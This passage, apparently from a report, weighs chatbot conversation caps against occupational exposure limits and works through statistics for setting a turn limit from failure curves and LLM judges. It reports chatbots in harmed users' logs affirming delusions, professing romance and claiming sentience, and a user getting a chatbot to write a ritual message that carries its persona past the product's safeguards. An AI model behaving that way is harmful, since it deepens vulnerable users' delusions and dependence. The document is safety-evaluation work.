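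A turn cap makes an even stronger assumption than Haber's rule, because it counts time and ignores intensity. Multiplying intensity by time, as Haber's rule does, would be an improvement but would probably still fail at very low and very high intensity. A coding conversation may never drift as far as a therapy-like one, however long it runs. In Lu's tests, a harmful role in the first message was sometimes enough to produce a harmful reply to the second.

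### Action levels and health surveillance

An action level is an exposure below the limit at which employers take extra precautions, such as more frequent monitoring or medical tests. OSHA's legal limit for noise is an eight-hour average of 90 dBA, but employers must start a hearing conservation program, including hearing tests, at 85 dBA. An action level would suit chat well because the product could check replies more closely, without interrupting the user, once a session reached a certain length or a sensitive subject.

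Health surveillance, which means testing workers for early signs of harm, is needed partly because exposure within the limit can still harm people. NIOSH estimates that 40 years of work at 85 dBA causes hearing loss in an additional 8% of workers, compared with 25% at OSHA's limit of 90 dBA. When NIOSH prepared its first noise criteria in 1972, most of its review consultants wanted an 85 dBA limit with mandatory hearing protection and hearing tests.

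A developer could ask volunteers at the start, and again some months later, whether they are sleeping badly or have stopped seeing friends. This is one of the more valuable ideas for chat, because transcripts don't show these things. However, the cause would be much harder to identify than in a hearing test, and the questions would be sensitive.

Surveillance can also mislead if it covers only people who remain exposed. Workers have to be fairly healthy to get and keep a job, so they tend to be healthier than the general population even if the job harms them. Epidemiologists call this the healthy worker effect. It can also distort comparisons within a workplace, because people who become ill often leave. If a solvent gives headaches to 200 of 1,000 new workers and 100 of those 200 quit, only 11% of the 900 workers surveyed afterward will have headaches, even though the solvent affected 20%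 of the original group.

A developer that surveyed only long-standing users would miss anyone who left after a harmful conversation. But the survey could also overstate harm, because distressed or dependent users may stay longer than others. A better study would follow everyone from their first session, including those who leave.

### Time limits and the hierarchy of controls

Occupational hygienists prefer to remove a hazard than to ration exposure to it. The hierarchy of controls ranks protective measures in roughly this order, starting with the most preferred:

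1. Elimination removes the hazard, for example by dropping a noisy step from a process.
2. Substitution replaces it with something less dangerous.
3. Engineering controls separate people from it, for example by enclosing the machine.
4. Administrative controls change how people work, for example by rotating them so that nobody spends too long near the machine.
5. Personal protective equipment, such as earplugs, protects each worker individually.

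AIHA presents the allowed noise times as an administrative control, which puts them fourth in the hierarchy of controls. They rank low because the machine stays just as loud, and protection depends on people following the schedule every day.

The hierarchy of controls is a reason not to rely on a turn cap alone. Training a model not to drift is closer to elimination or substitution, and Lu's activation capping resembles an engineering control. A turn cap leaves the model unchanged and limits the time the user spends with it.

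A turn cap is more reliable than most administrative controls in one respect, because software enforces it and nobody has to remember the rule. It is also quick to introduce. Microsoft capped Bing's sessions within days of the first strange exchanges, when a better model might have taken months. Employers use temporary schedules to limit noise exposure for the same reason, while they wait for a quieter machine. The hierarchy of controls allows this, but it implies that the employer should still replace the machine.

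### How exposure limits were set in practice

The history of threshold limit values shows the risk of using these methods without good data or independent oversight. According to ACGIH, nearly all workers can be exposed at these limits every day without adverse effects. Two papers published around 1990 challenged that claim, one by examining who had supplied the evidence and the other by examining what it showed.

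Castleman and Ziem (1988), in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, reviewed the official justifications for nearly 600 limits. For 104 substances, they judged that unpublished communications from companies had been important, and for 15 of those the justification cited nothing else. They could find written copies of far less than half of this material, some of which had reached the committee that set the limits by telephone. Employees of Dow and DuPont were also primarily responsible for drafting limits on chemicals that their own companies made. Castleman and Ziem acknowledged that other experts' judgments would have produced a slightly different list from their 104.

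Their account of vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, shows how this could delay a stricter limit. In the mid-1960s, the ACGIH committee proposed lowering the limit from 500 ppm to 50 ppm. The proposal came from a scientist at the oil company Esso and relied largely on animal tests by Theodore Torkelson of Dow, so industry's own evidence supported the change. The committee's chair, Herbert Stokinger, then met 50 company representatives and heard that industrial experience suggested 50 ppm might be too low. The committee postponed the change at Torkelson's suggestion.

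ACGIH lowered its vinyl chloride limit only to 200 ppm in 1971. Three years later, vinyl chloride workers were found to have died of a rare liver cancer, and OSHA set a limit of 1 ppm. Industry met that limit and soon resumed its growth. ACGIH did not adopt 5 ppm until 1977. Torkelson had primary responsibility for ACGIH's limit from 1971, while Dow was a major manufacturer of the gas. Egilman and Reinert's *The Origin and Development of the Asbestos Threshold Limit Value* gives a similar history of asbestos and concludes that the guideline was known to be inadequate when it was first proposed.

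Roach and Rappaport (1990), in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, reviewed the studies that ACGIH itself had cited, looking for groups with both the exposure and the number of people affected reported. Among people exposed at or below the limit, 17% had adverse effects in the studies cited in 1976 and 14% in those cited in 1986. For irritants in the 1976 list, it was 93 of 174 people. The limit for butyl alcohol, for instance, was 50 ppm, although all ten volunteers exposed to that concentration had reported pronounced throat irritation.

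Roach and Rappaport also compared the limits with the exposures reported in the cited studies. The two were clearly correlated, and a typical limit was within a factor of two of the average reported exposure. They concluded that the limits reflected what industry had already achieved more than what was safe.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because plants tend to keep concentrations lower for chemicals that are more toxic, and limits based purely on health would also be lower for those chemicals. The 17% figure combines mild irritation with signs of lung disease, and half of the groups in the 1976 data had no more than about ten people. Even with these weaknesses, a rate of one person in six or seven is hard to reconcile with a promise to protect nearly all workers.

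Stokinger defended the limits in 1988, maintaining that in more than 40 years no case of serious health effects had occurred where exposures stayed at or below them. Roach and Rappaport asked why, in that case, the limits had fallen from 100 ppm to 10 ppm for benzene and from 500 ppm to 5 ppm for vinyl chloride. Another former chair, Hervey Elkins, partly supported the critics and hinted at "chicanery" by industry consultants.

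One of the critics later assessed recent changes more favorably. Rappaport (1993), in *Threshold limit values, permissible exposure limits, and feasibility*, found that the reductions ACGIH proposed between 1989 and 1991 had a median of 7.5-fold, compared with 2.0- to 2.5-fold for the same substances in earlier decades. Rappaport still considered the traditional procedures ad hoc, and contrasted them with OSHA's formal assessments of risk and feasibility. Castleman and Ziem (1994) responded with *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists: Low Threshold of Credibility*, which opens with a 1966 DuPont memo on the importance of giving ACGIH data, particularly where DuPont thought a limit was too low.

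AIHA's *The TLV Journey* (2016) defends the limits as the objective opinions of volunteer experts who review the peer-reviewed literature, and notes that ACGIH sometimes gets permission to release unpublished data. Such releases would address part of Castleman and Ziem's complaint about secrecy, but don't rebut their account of earlier decades. ACGIH now states that its values "will not adequately protect all workers" and are not fine lines between safe and dangerous conditions.

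A turn cap can have the same problems. The developer sells the product, holds most of the usage data and sets the limit. Bing's five-turn cap seems to have reflected how many turns users needed, much as the chemical limits seem to have reflected what factories could already achieve. A cap chosen this way may inconvenience few users, but the number doesn't show how much protection it gives. Outsiders could judge a cap much better if the developer published how the failure rate changes with conversation length, how it defines failure and why it chose that number.

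### Where the analogy breaks down

For a chemical, a single curve links exposure to harm in the worker. Chat has two curves, one linking the conversation so far to misbehavior by the model and another linking that misbehavior to harm in the user. Turns are like the hours a machine has been running, and bad replies are like the fumes it gives off. A turn cap limits the running time, but harm to the user depends on the bad replies.

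Most of the controlled tests measure only the first curve, but the benefit of a cap also depends on the second. Suppose a cap reduces the number of bad replies a user receives in a week from ten to five. If harm is proportional to the number of bad replies, the cap halves it. If one bad reply is enough to cause harm, as when a user follows dangerous medication advice, the cap may make no difference. If harm begins only after eight bad replies, the cap prevents it. Without the second curve, a developer could set a cap that meets a target for misbehavior but wouldn't know how many people it protects.

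In a conversation, the source of harm also changes during exposure. A solvent's toxicity stays the same throughout a shift, but a model's replies depend on the conversation so far. They can also affect the user's next message, so each side may push the other further. Two people can therefore spend 30 turns with the same model and receive very different doses. Hygienists can measure the air around a worker without considering the worker's mood, but how a chatbot's failure rate changes over a conversation always depends on the particular combination of model and user.

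Limits for chemicals can also stay in use for a long time because the chemicals don't change. Rappaport found that the median age of the threshold limit values in the 1991–1992 list was 16.5 years. That was slow even for chemicals, since new evidence of harm kept appearing, but old studies of a chemical such as benzene still applied to it. Developers may replace a chatbot's model within months, and the new model's curve can have a different shape, so a turn cap would need new tests with each major release. Evidence about the second curve might last longer, because people's reactions to flattery or bad medical advice probably change more slowly than the models do.

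Workers gain nothing from breathing solvent, so reducing their exposure does them no direct harm. ACGIH's booklet advised keeping all contaminants as low as practical, and Roach and Rappaport recommended keeping average exposure between a tenth and a quarter of the limit. The same advice makes little sense for conversations, which people choose to have and often find useful. A limit on turns removes good replies along with bad ones. A chatbot is more like a medicine with side effects than a pollutant, since a dose can be too small as well as too large. Users can also respond to a limit by going elsewhere, which is much harder for factory workers.

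Finally, workplace limits assume that people recover between shifts. An eight-hour day leaves 16 hours for the body to clear a chemical. If the body clears half of it every four hours, about 6% is left by the next shift. If clearing half takes 16 hours, half is left, and the amount in the body builds up over the week. Longer shifts increase exposure and shorten recovery, and the Brief and Scala model, one of the methods that ACGIH describes, adjusts for both. For a 12-hour shift, it multiplies the limit by 8/12 for the longer exposure and by 12/16 for the shorter rest, which cuts the limit in half.

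A reset clears the model's context at once, apart from anything the product keeps in persistent memory. Nobody has measured how long the user takes to recover. Tiredness may pass after a night's sleep, but a delusional belief or an attachment to the chatbot can last for months. Someone who thinks over what the chatbot said between sessions may return with a stronger belief.

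## Setting a turn limit from data

No developer appears to have published a failure curve behind its conversation limit. When Microsoft capped Bing conversations at 5 turns after trouble at 15 questions, it cited figures on how many turns people used, not on how often the model failed at each turn. It had most of the tools to measure those failures. Its April 2023 account of Bing's safeguards describes using a language model to play the user in conversations designed to turn harmful. GPT-4 then labeled the results, under instructions that staff refined until its labels agreed well with human ones. The account mentions the turn limit but gives no number or curve for it.

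California's governor signed a set of bills to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

A team that wanted to set a turn cap from evidence could proceed as follows:

1. Define the misbehavior, and how severe it must be to count, before collecting data.
2. Sample conversations separately for each type of use.
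3. Assign the length of the earlier conversation at random, and continue past the first failure.
4. Vary turns and tokens separately.
5. Check the judge's error rates against human ratings.
6. Fit the failure rate at each turn, choose a tolerable increase, and take the lower confidence bound on the turn where the curve reaches it.
7. Compare the failures prevented with the use lost.
8. Trial the cap on randomly chosen users.
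9. Repeat the process for each new model.

### Defining a failure

Rudeness, dangerous medical advice and agreement with a delusion need separate curves, because they may rise at different rates and deserve different tolerances. Each also needs a severity threshold. Hu and colleagues counted a reply as a failure if its safety score fell below 2 on a scale from −3 to 3, then checked that their method still outperformed the alternatives at other thresholds. A developer should check its turn limit the same way. If the limit moves from turn 10 to turn 40 when the threshold moves by one point, the data don't support either number.

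The list of failures may also be incomplete. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next session will contain a type of failure not seen in any earlier session. The bound stays valid even if the team checks it after every session. The researchers tested it by repeatedly drawing 3,000 sessions from a collection of 4,961 whose failure types they already knew, so they could compare the bound with the true chance.

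A rougher estimate of the chance that the next session will contain a new type of failure is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of sessions. If six types each appeared once in 3,000 sessions, the chance is about 0.2%, which is large for a team trying to measure changes of a few tenths of a percentage point.

### Building the test conversations

A random sample of usage may contain thousands of coding sessions and very few conversations with people in crisis, so the team should draw a fixed number of conversations from each type of use. It should weight the results by actual usage only when it wants an overall figure. Weilnhammer's audit gave each of its 30 simulated user profiles the same number of conversations. This works well for comparing profiles, but the average across them doesn't describe the public.

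The team could take a user's message from turn 30 of a recorded conversation and randomly choose whether the model sees the previous 0, 4, 9, 19 or 29 turns. The model would then answer the same message as turn 1, 5, 10, 20 or 30. Random assignment keeps distressed users and provocative messages from being concentrated at the longer lengths, as they might be in ordinary logs. The design also imitates a reset, which deletes the earlier turns and leaves the user's next message.

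Replaying recorded conversations with and without their history has some drawbacks. A message such as "What about the other one?" makes no sense without its history, so the team would have to exclude or rewrite it. The judge should see the whole conversation even when the model doesn't, because otherwise a reply that helps someone carry out a plan they announced ten turns earlier will look harmless. And if an older model wrote the recorded replies, the new model will be continuing from the older model's concessions rather than its own.

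Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, call the last of these problems the transport assumption. When evaluators test whether an AI agent can complete a dangerous task, they often start it partway through. The results apply to real use only if the agent is no more likely to succeed from the states it reaches by itself than from the prepared ones, and evaluators cannot check this from the test itself. For a turn cap, the team could run some conversations between simulated users and the new model from the first turn, and see whether the curves match.

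Those simulated users should continue to the assigned length even after a failure. If they stop at the first failure, the team cannot tell whether the model would have recovered or kept misbehaving, which determines how much a reset would help.

Varying turns and tokens separately requires four groups of conversations. The earlier conversation could have 10 or 30 turns and 6,000 or 18,000 tokens, with the same user requests in all four groups. The longer messages would add detail rather than pressure. If the failure rate depends on the number of turns at both token counts, a turn cap limits the right variable. If it depends on tokens, the cap would needlessly interrupt people who write short messages. Laban and colleagues varied turns in a similar way, but they measured competence rather than misbehavior.

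### A worked limit

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the failure rate is 0.2% at turn 1 and rises by 0.02 percentage points with each further turn:

r(t) = 0.2% + 0.02% × (t − 1).

The developer decides to tolerate 0.2 percentage points of extra risk compared with turn 1. This is the benchmark dose method with turns as the dose. The extra risk reaches that level when t − 1 = 10, so the limit is turn 11, where the failure rate is 0.4%, twice the starting rate.

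The tolerance is a value judgment and cannot be derived from the data. If the product sends a million replies a day at turn 11, an increase of 0.2 percentage points in the rate of bad replies means 2,000 more of them a day at that turn alone. That may be acceptable if the replies are curt, but not if they encourage self-harm.

In practice the team would have to estimate the slope. Bogdanov and colleagues fitted their marshmallow data with a regression that could also be used here:

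log[h / (1 − h)] = α(t) + β × x,

where h is the hazard, α(t) is a separate level for each step and x describes the experimental conditions, such as the persona. To get the failure rate instead of the hazard, the team would replace h with r and keep the replies that follow a first failure. But a separate level for each turn is very noisy when failures are rare. With 3,000 replies at turn 1 and a true rate of 0.2%, the team expects 6 failures and could easily see anywhere from 2 to 11. It therefore has to fit a smoother curve across the turns, and preferably several curves, because the limit may depend on which one it picks.

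The table shows the results if the team scores replies at every turn from 1 to 30 and fits a straight line to the scores. The middle column gives the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the slope, and the last column gives the resulting turn limit.

| Replies scored at each turn | Slope could be as high as | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.040 points per turn | Turn 6 |
| 3,000 | 0.024 points per turn | Turn 9 |
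| 30,000 | 0.021 points per turn | Turn 10 |

The best estimate of the slope is 0.02 in every row, which on its own would set the limit at turn 11. As with a benchmark dose, sparse data lead to a stricter limit, so the developer has a reason to collect more. These figures assume that failures at different turns are independent, but failures in the same conversation probably cluster. A real analysis should therefore resample whole conversations, refit the curve each time and use the spread of the resulting limits. The uncertainty would usually be larger than in the table.

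If the slope in coding conversations is only 0.002 points per turn, the same tolerance gives a limit of turn 101. Capping everyone at 11 turns would stop programmers when their extra risk was a tenth of what the developer tolerates, while capping everyone at 101 would let the extra risk in other conversations reach 2 points, ten times the tolerance. A cap based on the average of the two slopes would be too low for programmers and too high for everyone else, so a single cap makes sense only if the curves for different uses are similar.

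The team also has to weigh the failures a cap prevents against the useful conversations it interrupts. With the slope of 0.02, a 20-turn conversation has 0.078 expected failures. A cap at turn 11 splits it into sessions of 11 and 9 turns, which together have 0.058. If resets work perfectly and people still send the same messages, the cap prevents one failure for about every 50 conversations of this length that it interrupts. For coding, it prevents one for about every 500.

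Fifty interruptions seem justified if they prevent one reply that encourages suicide, but not if they prevent only one rude reply. If a developer published the ratio of interruptions to bad replies prevented alongside its cap, others could criticize its choice much more easily.

### The cost of rare events

A test may find no cases of the most serious failures even if their true rate is above zero. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence. That rate is about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes its use in medicine, where researchers have recommended reporting an upper bound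 for complications that have not yet occurred.

One published example is *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), which tests a system that translates plain-language descriptions into engineering models. All 604 test cases succeeded, and the exact calculation puts the failure rate below about 0.5% with 95% confidence. The researchers apply this bound only to the mixture of cases and models they tested. A chatbot developer would have to be equally careful, since success on homework questions is no evidence about conversations with people in crisis.

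By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% at turn 30 takes about 3,000 conversations that reach turn 30, with no failures. If the developer relies on ordinary usage and only 1% of chats get that far, it has to collect 300,000 chats. To test five types of use separately, it would need 3,000 long conversations for each. If one of the 3,000 conversations failed, the developer would need about 4,700 in total, with no second failure, to reach the same bound.

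Checking the results repeatedly also increases the number of conversations required. A team that checks ten times, and would declare success at any check, has ten chances to be wrong. The simplest correction divides the 5% error allowance by ten, which raises the bound from 3/n to 5.3/n and the requirement from 3,000 conversations to 5,300. With bounds designed for continuous checking, like the one for unseen failure types, the team doesn't have to fix the number of checks in advance.

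Rare failures also make it hard to show that the failure rate has risen. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when failures are rare, the lower end of an exact confidence interval is often zero unless the sample is extremely large. In the worked example, a team that compared only turn 1 with turn 11 would need about 9,200 replies at each turn to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase from 0.2% to 0.4%. Fitting a line through all 30 turns takes far fewer replies per turn, but only because it assumes a line is the right shape.

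The conversations also have to be independent. A hundred conversations of 30 turns contain 3,000 replies, but these aren't 3,000 independent trials if something about a conversation, such as its topic, affects all the replies in it. Yanambaka Venkata's team gives an extreme case in which a hidden factor decides every outcome in a series. If the factor is present 1% of the time, the chance of two successes in a row is also 1%, not the 0.01% you would get by multiplying the two probabilities.

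The number of attempts that a clean test record can support also depends on whether a reset erases the agent's progress. In another of the team's examples, an agent has to pass four steps to complete a dangerous task, and it failed all ten tests of each step. The testers want 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task is at most 1%. The test results support this for up to 169 attempts if each failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

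Similarly, a user who persuades a chatbot step by step must start over if a reset wipes out the earlier concessions. If the user can paste them into the next session, or the product's memory carries them over, the same test results justify much less confidence. The test should therefore include sessions that begin with a pasted summary or a stored memory profile.

### Judge errors

A test with 3,000 replies at each of 30 turns produces 90,000 replies, too many for people to read, so a language model usually has to judge them. The model's mistakes can outnumber the actual failures. Suppose it flags 90% of bad replies (its sensitivity) and passes 99% of acceptable ones (its specificity). If 0.2% of replies are bad, it correctly flags 0.18% of all replies and wrongly flags about another 1%. The reported failure rate is then about 1.18%, almost six times the true rate, and 85% of the flags are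 false alarms.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that two statisticians, Rogan and Gladen, published in 1978. Lee's team applies it to the share of correct answers. For misbehavior, it becomes

r = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

where p is the share of replies that the judge flags and r is the estimated true rate. Here that gives (0.0118 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.89, or 0.2%.

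The correction works only if the team knows the judge's error rates precisely. If the true specificity is 98.8% and the team uses 99%, the corrected rate is 0.42% instead of 0.2%. To estimate specificity to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to label about 38,000 acceptable replies. Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the human-labeled sample. In one of their examples, about 200 labeled cases are enough for an interval 10 percentage points wide. That is narrow enough to compare models that score 60% and 80%, but far too wide to measure a rate of 0.2%.

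This problem affects a turn limit less than it affects the failure rate, because the limit depends on how much the rate has risen since turn 1. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable replies at every turn, those false alarms cancel out when the team subtracts one turn's rate from another's. In the worked example, the flagged share rises from 1.18% at turn 1 to 1.36% at turn 11, and dividing the difference by 0.89 recovers the true increase of 0.2 points. The false alarms still add noise, which with 3,000 replies per turn would lower the limit from turn 9 to turn 8 even if the team knew the judge's error rates exactly.

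But if the judge becomes stricter as conversations get longer, the errors no longer cancel. Even if the model had not changed, a fall in specificity from 99% at turn 1 to 98.8% at turn 11 would look like an increase of 0.22 points, which is more than the tolerance. The team should therefore compare the judge with people separately at early and late turns.

Weilnhammer and colleagues reduced this risk by showing their turn-level judge one exchange at a time, so the text it scored didn't grow with the conversation. They acknowledge that such a judge cannot account for how earlier context changes the meaning of a reply. A team could score a sample with and without the earlier context and check whether the slopes agree.

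Having people read every flagged reply may be more practical. Of the 90,000 replies in the example, the judge would flag about 1,300, and readers would confirm about 400 of those as failures. This removes the false alarms but leaves about 44 failures that the judge missed among almost 89,000 unflagged replies. A random check of 1,000 unflagged replies would probably find one or none.

To measure how many failures the judge misses, the team would have to plant some. Weilnhammer's team had Grok 4 write deliberately good and bad replies, and the judge told them apart almost perfectly. Planted failures tend to be blatant, though, so the judge probably does worse on real ones. Human readers are also an imperfect standard. The doctors in that study often disagreed about the same exchange, so each flag needs at least two readers and a rule for settling disagreements.

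### Curves without a natural threshold

A straight line has no turn at which the model starts to go wrong, though people often expect the data to show one. The limit of turn 11 in the worked example comes entirely from the tolerance, and doubling the tolerance to 0.4 points would move the limit to turn 21.

A turn limit is even harder to set when the failure rate levels off. Suppose the rate climbs in equal steps from 0.2% at turn 1 to 1% at turn 5 and then stays there. A tolerance of 0.2 points above the turn 1 rate gives a limit of turn 2, and a tolerance of 0.79 points gives turn 4. A tolerance of 0.8 points gives no limit, because the increase over turn 1 never exceeds 0.8 points. When such a small change in tolerance removes a 4-turn limit entirely, a cap is probably the wrong tool, and the developer should work on the first few replies instead.

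A limit would have a better basis if the failure rate stayed low for a while and then began to climb. Two of the eight models in the marshmallow experiment showed something like this, with a second rise in the hazard over the last six steps. To test for such a change point, the team can fit a line with a bend in it:

r(t) = a + b × (t − 1) + c × max(0, t − τ).

Here τ is the turn where the curve bends, b is the slope before the bend, and c is the change in slope after it. The team fits the curve for every plausible value of τ, keeps the best fit, and checks how much better it fits the data than a straight line does.

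The usual significance test is misleading here because the team has searched for the best-looking bend. With 28 candidate turns, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would be 76% if the tests were independent. The true figure is lower because neighboring turns give similar results, but still well above 5%. A better method is to simulate many data sets from a straight line fitted to the data, run the same search on each, and record the largest improvement in fit. If fewer than 5% of the simulated searches find an improvement as large as the one in the real data, the bend is probably real.

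The team should also report the range of turns where the bend could be. If it could be anywhere between turn 8 and turn 26, the team knows that the slope changes but not where to put the cap. It would help to confirm the bend on conversations that weren't used to find it. A scripted test can also create a bend itself, for example if the simulated users all raise a dangerous subject at turn 12. This is another reason to vary when the subject comes up.

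### Trialing the cap and repeating the test

A limit chosen by the procedure so far is still based on a prediction of what a cap would do. To test it, the developer could randomly assign users to different limits, such as no cap, 10 turns and 20 turns, and count the bad replies each person receives over several weeks. It should assign users rather than sessions, because someone who reaches the limit may immediately start another session. It should count bad replies across all of a person's sessions and keep people who stop using the product in their assigned group. It should also record how often people finish what they came to do.

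Suppose people without a cap receive an average of 0.20 bad replies a week, and the developer expects a cap to reduce this to 0.15. A one-week trial would need about 1,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, if bad replies occur independently. If a few people receive most of the bad replies, it could need several times as many. Large developers could easily run such a trial, but it would measure the model's misbehavior and not the most serious harms to users. To detect a fall in a severe outcome from 10 to 5 per million users, a trial would need about 4.7 million people in each group if it counted each person once.

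The results would also go out of date quickly. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports that the same model API, tested two months apart, showed a complete reversal in behavior. It also found conversations in which a behavior averaged nearly the same level but followed very different paths from turn to turn. A developer therefore can't assume that an old limit still works because a new model has a similar overall failure rate. Microsoft says it updated its measurements of Bing each time the product changed, and developers would need to do the same with the measurements behind a turn cap.

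The developer also needs to recheck the judge for each release, even if the judge hasn't changed. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judges' accuracy as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a perfect judge scores 1 and one that guesses scores 0. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when it judged answers from one small model and 0.09 when it judged answers from another. In one of the two subjects Fiedler examined in detail, using the same judge error rates for both models made the better one look clearly worse. A developer can reuse its test messages and analysis for each release, but it has to pay for new human labels every time.

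## What happens after users reach the limit

A user who reaches a turn cap can open a new session, switch to another product or stop. Premises 3, 4 and 5 of the case for a cap depend on which option users choose and what they bring into the next session. No published study seems to have followed users before and after a cap, so the evidence is indirect. The most detailed evidence comes from people who had no cap and still opened hundreds of sessions.

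### Chat logs from 19 people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the chat histories of 19 people who reported, or whose relatives reported, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Some had answered a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a nonprofit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Of the messages for which the researchers could identify the model, 81% involved GPT-4o.

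The researchers read samples of the logs and wrote 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a user's suicidal thoughts or a chatbot's claim to have feelings. Gemini 3 Flash then read each message, along with the three before it, and scored from 0 to 10 how well each code fit. A score of 7 counted as a match for most codes, but codes about harm and a few others required a 9.

Gemini overcounted, finding 49 matches in 280 randomly drawn messages where a majority of human raters found 25, so some of its totals may be about twice as high as a human count. It was more accurate on romantic messages, where the raters confirmed 20 of the 24 matches they checked. Two researchers read every message flagged for users' suicidal or violent thoughts, and kept 69 of the 81 flagged for suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts.

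The median conversation had 14 messages, but the mean was about 82. The shorter half of the conversations, with 14 messages or fewer each, held at most about 33,000 messages in total, so the longer half held more than 90% of all messages. The longest conversation had 5,067 messages.

These users also had many separate conversations. Eleven of the 19 logs contain more than 100 conversations each, and one contains 984, spread over 583 days. The 5,067-message conversation came very early in a log that contains more than 300 others.

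A session cap might do little to restrict a heavy user. The log with 984 conversations averages 208 messages a day, or about 104 turns. Under Bing's later cap of 30 turns, the same messages would have needed at least 2,024 sessions, or three to four a day. The user already opened one or two a day, so the cap would have meant clicking "new topic" about two more times a day. Bing's original daily limit of 50 turns would have cut the total by more than half, unless the user went to another product.

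This counts against premise 4, that users do not make up the lost exposure elsewhere. But these people chose to start new sessions, and some might have stopped if the software had ended their sessions for them. The logs don't show whether this would happen, because none of them records a cap.

### Romantic messages and conversation length

By Gemini's count, all 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot at least once, and 15 did so in at least five messages. After such a message, the odds that the chatbot would express romantic interest within the next three messages were 7.4 times the baseline, and the odds that it would claim or imply that it was sentient were 3.9 times.

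Conversations also continued for longer after a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot. Moore and colleagues compared messages at the same relative point in a conversation, such as halfway through, and found that more than twice as many messages followed a romantic message as followed other messages. When the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, the rest of the conversation was more than 50% longer.

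The comparison shows that romantic messages are more common in long conversations, but it doesn't show that romance keeps people talking. At the same relative point, a longer conversation has more messages left. For example, a message halfway through a 1,000-message conversation has 500 messages after it, while one halfway through a 100-message conversation has 50. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that these topics could either promote heavy use or result from it.

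The sample has larger limitations. The participants volunteered because they had been harmed, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. The study had no comparison group of people who used chatbots just as heavily and came to no harm. It therefore can't show how common such harm is, whether the chatbot caused it, or whether one long session is worse than many short ones. The logs also include no diagnoses and often cover only part of a person's history, and five consist of a single conversation.

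### What survives a reset

A second analysis of the same 19 users partly supports Premise 3, that a reset removes the cause of drift. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) modeled how delusional content passed between the users and their chatbots. Users influenced the chatbot strongly but briefly, while the chatbot's influence on users lasted longer. The chatbot's influence on itself was the strongest, and it carried delusions through a conversation.

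If that is right, a reset breaks the most important link by deleting the chatbot's earlier replies. But it doesn't change what the user believes, and the user's influence on the chatbot is strong in the short term. Someone who restates a delusion in the first message of a new session may quickly get the chatbot to agree again. The finding also comes from a statistical model of existing logs. If a conversation stays on one delusional topic, each reply will resemble the last whether or not the earlier reply influenced it.

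Persistent memory can also bring back some of the deleted text without any effort from the user. In Jain's experiment, a short memory profile made some models much more sycophantic than the full conversation did. Software can also summarize an old conversation automatically and put the summary in the new context. Summaries tend to keep conclusions and drop the hesitations around them, so a summary of a delusional conversation may carry the delusion into the new one.

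Users can also bring text back on purpose, and some put a lot of work into getting around a reset. One of Moore's participants asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the product's safeguards. The user pasted the message into multiple conversations and kept revising it, and the chatbot then claimed that it had caused "emergent behavior". Other participants designed rituals and coded messages to carry over the memory of "their" chatbot, or to check at the start of a session that it was still the same one.

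How much this matters depends on how much drift carries over into each new session. In the earlier example, the failure rate is 0.1% times the turn number, and a user sends 100 messages in sessions of 10 turns. If half the drift carries over, the second session begins as if five turns had already passed, so its first reply is as likely to fail as the sixth reply in the first session.

| Share of drift carried into each new session | Expected failures over 100 turns |
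|---|---|
| None (a perfect reset) | 0.55 |
| Half | 1.35 |
| Nine-tenths | 3.69 |
| All (the same as no cap) | 5.05 |

In this example, a cap still helps a lot if half the drift returns, but it prevents only about a quarter of the failures if nine-tenths of the drift returns. No study has measured how much actually returns. The share is probably low for someone who asks about a recipe and then a tax form, and high for someone who pastes in a persona.

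### Warning signs that a reset erases

A reset deletes useful context along with harmful context. If a user mentions suicide in one session and asks about the lethal dose of a drug in the next, the question may look like a student's. The same problem arose in Jamil and Schmitt's medication test.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 14, 2026) describes a partial solution called safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI distinguishes them from ordinary memory, which personalizes replies. So far they cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

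OpenAI tested these changes, along with new training in how to use context, on difficult conversations designed to emulate high-risk situations. The improvements in how often the model gave the intended safe response were as follows:

| Type of risk | Within one long conversation | Across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 50% | 39% |
| Harm to others | 16% | 52% |

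These gains are hard to interpret because OpenAI gives no starting rates. If the gains are relative, a 50% improvement could mean that the share of safe replies rose from 60% to 90%, or from 20% to 30%, which would still leave most replies unsafe. The tests also concentrate on hard cases, so they don't show how many dangerous replies the changes prevent in ordinary use.

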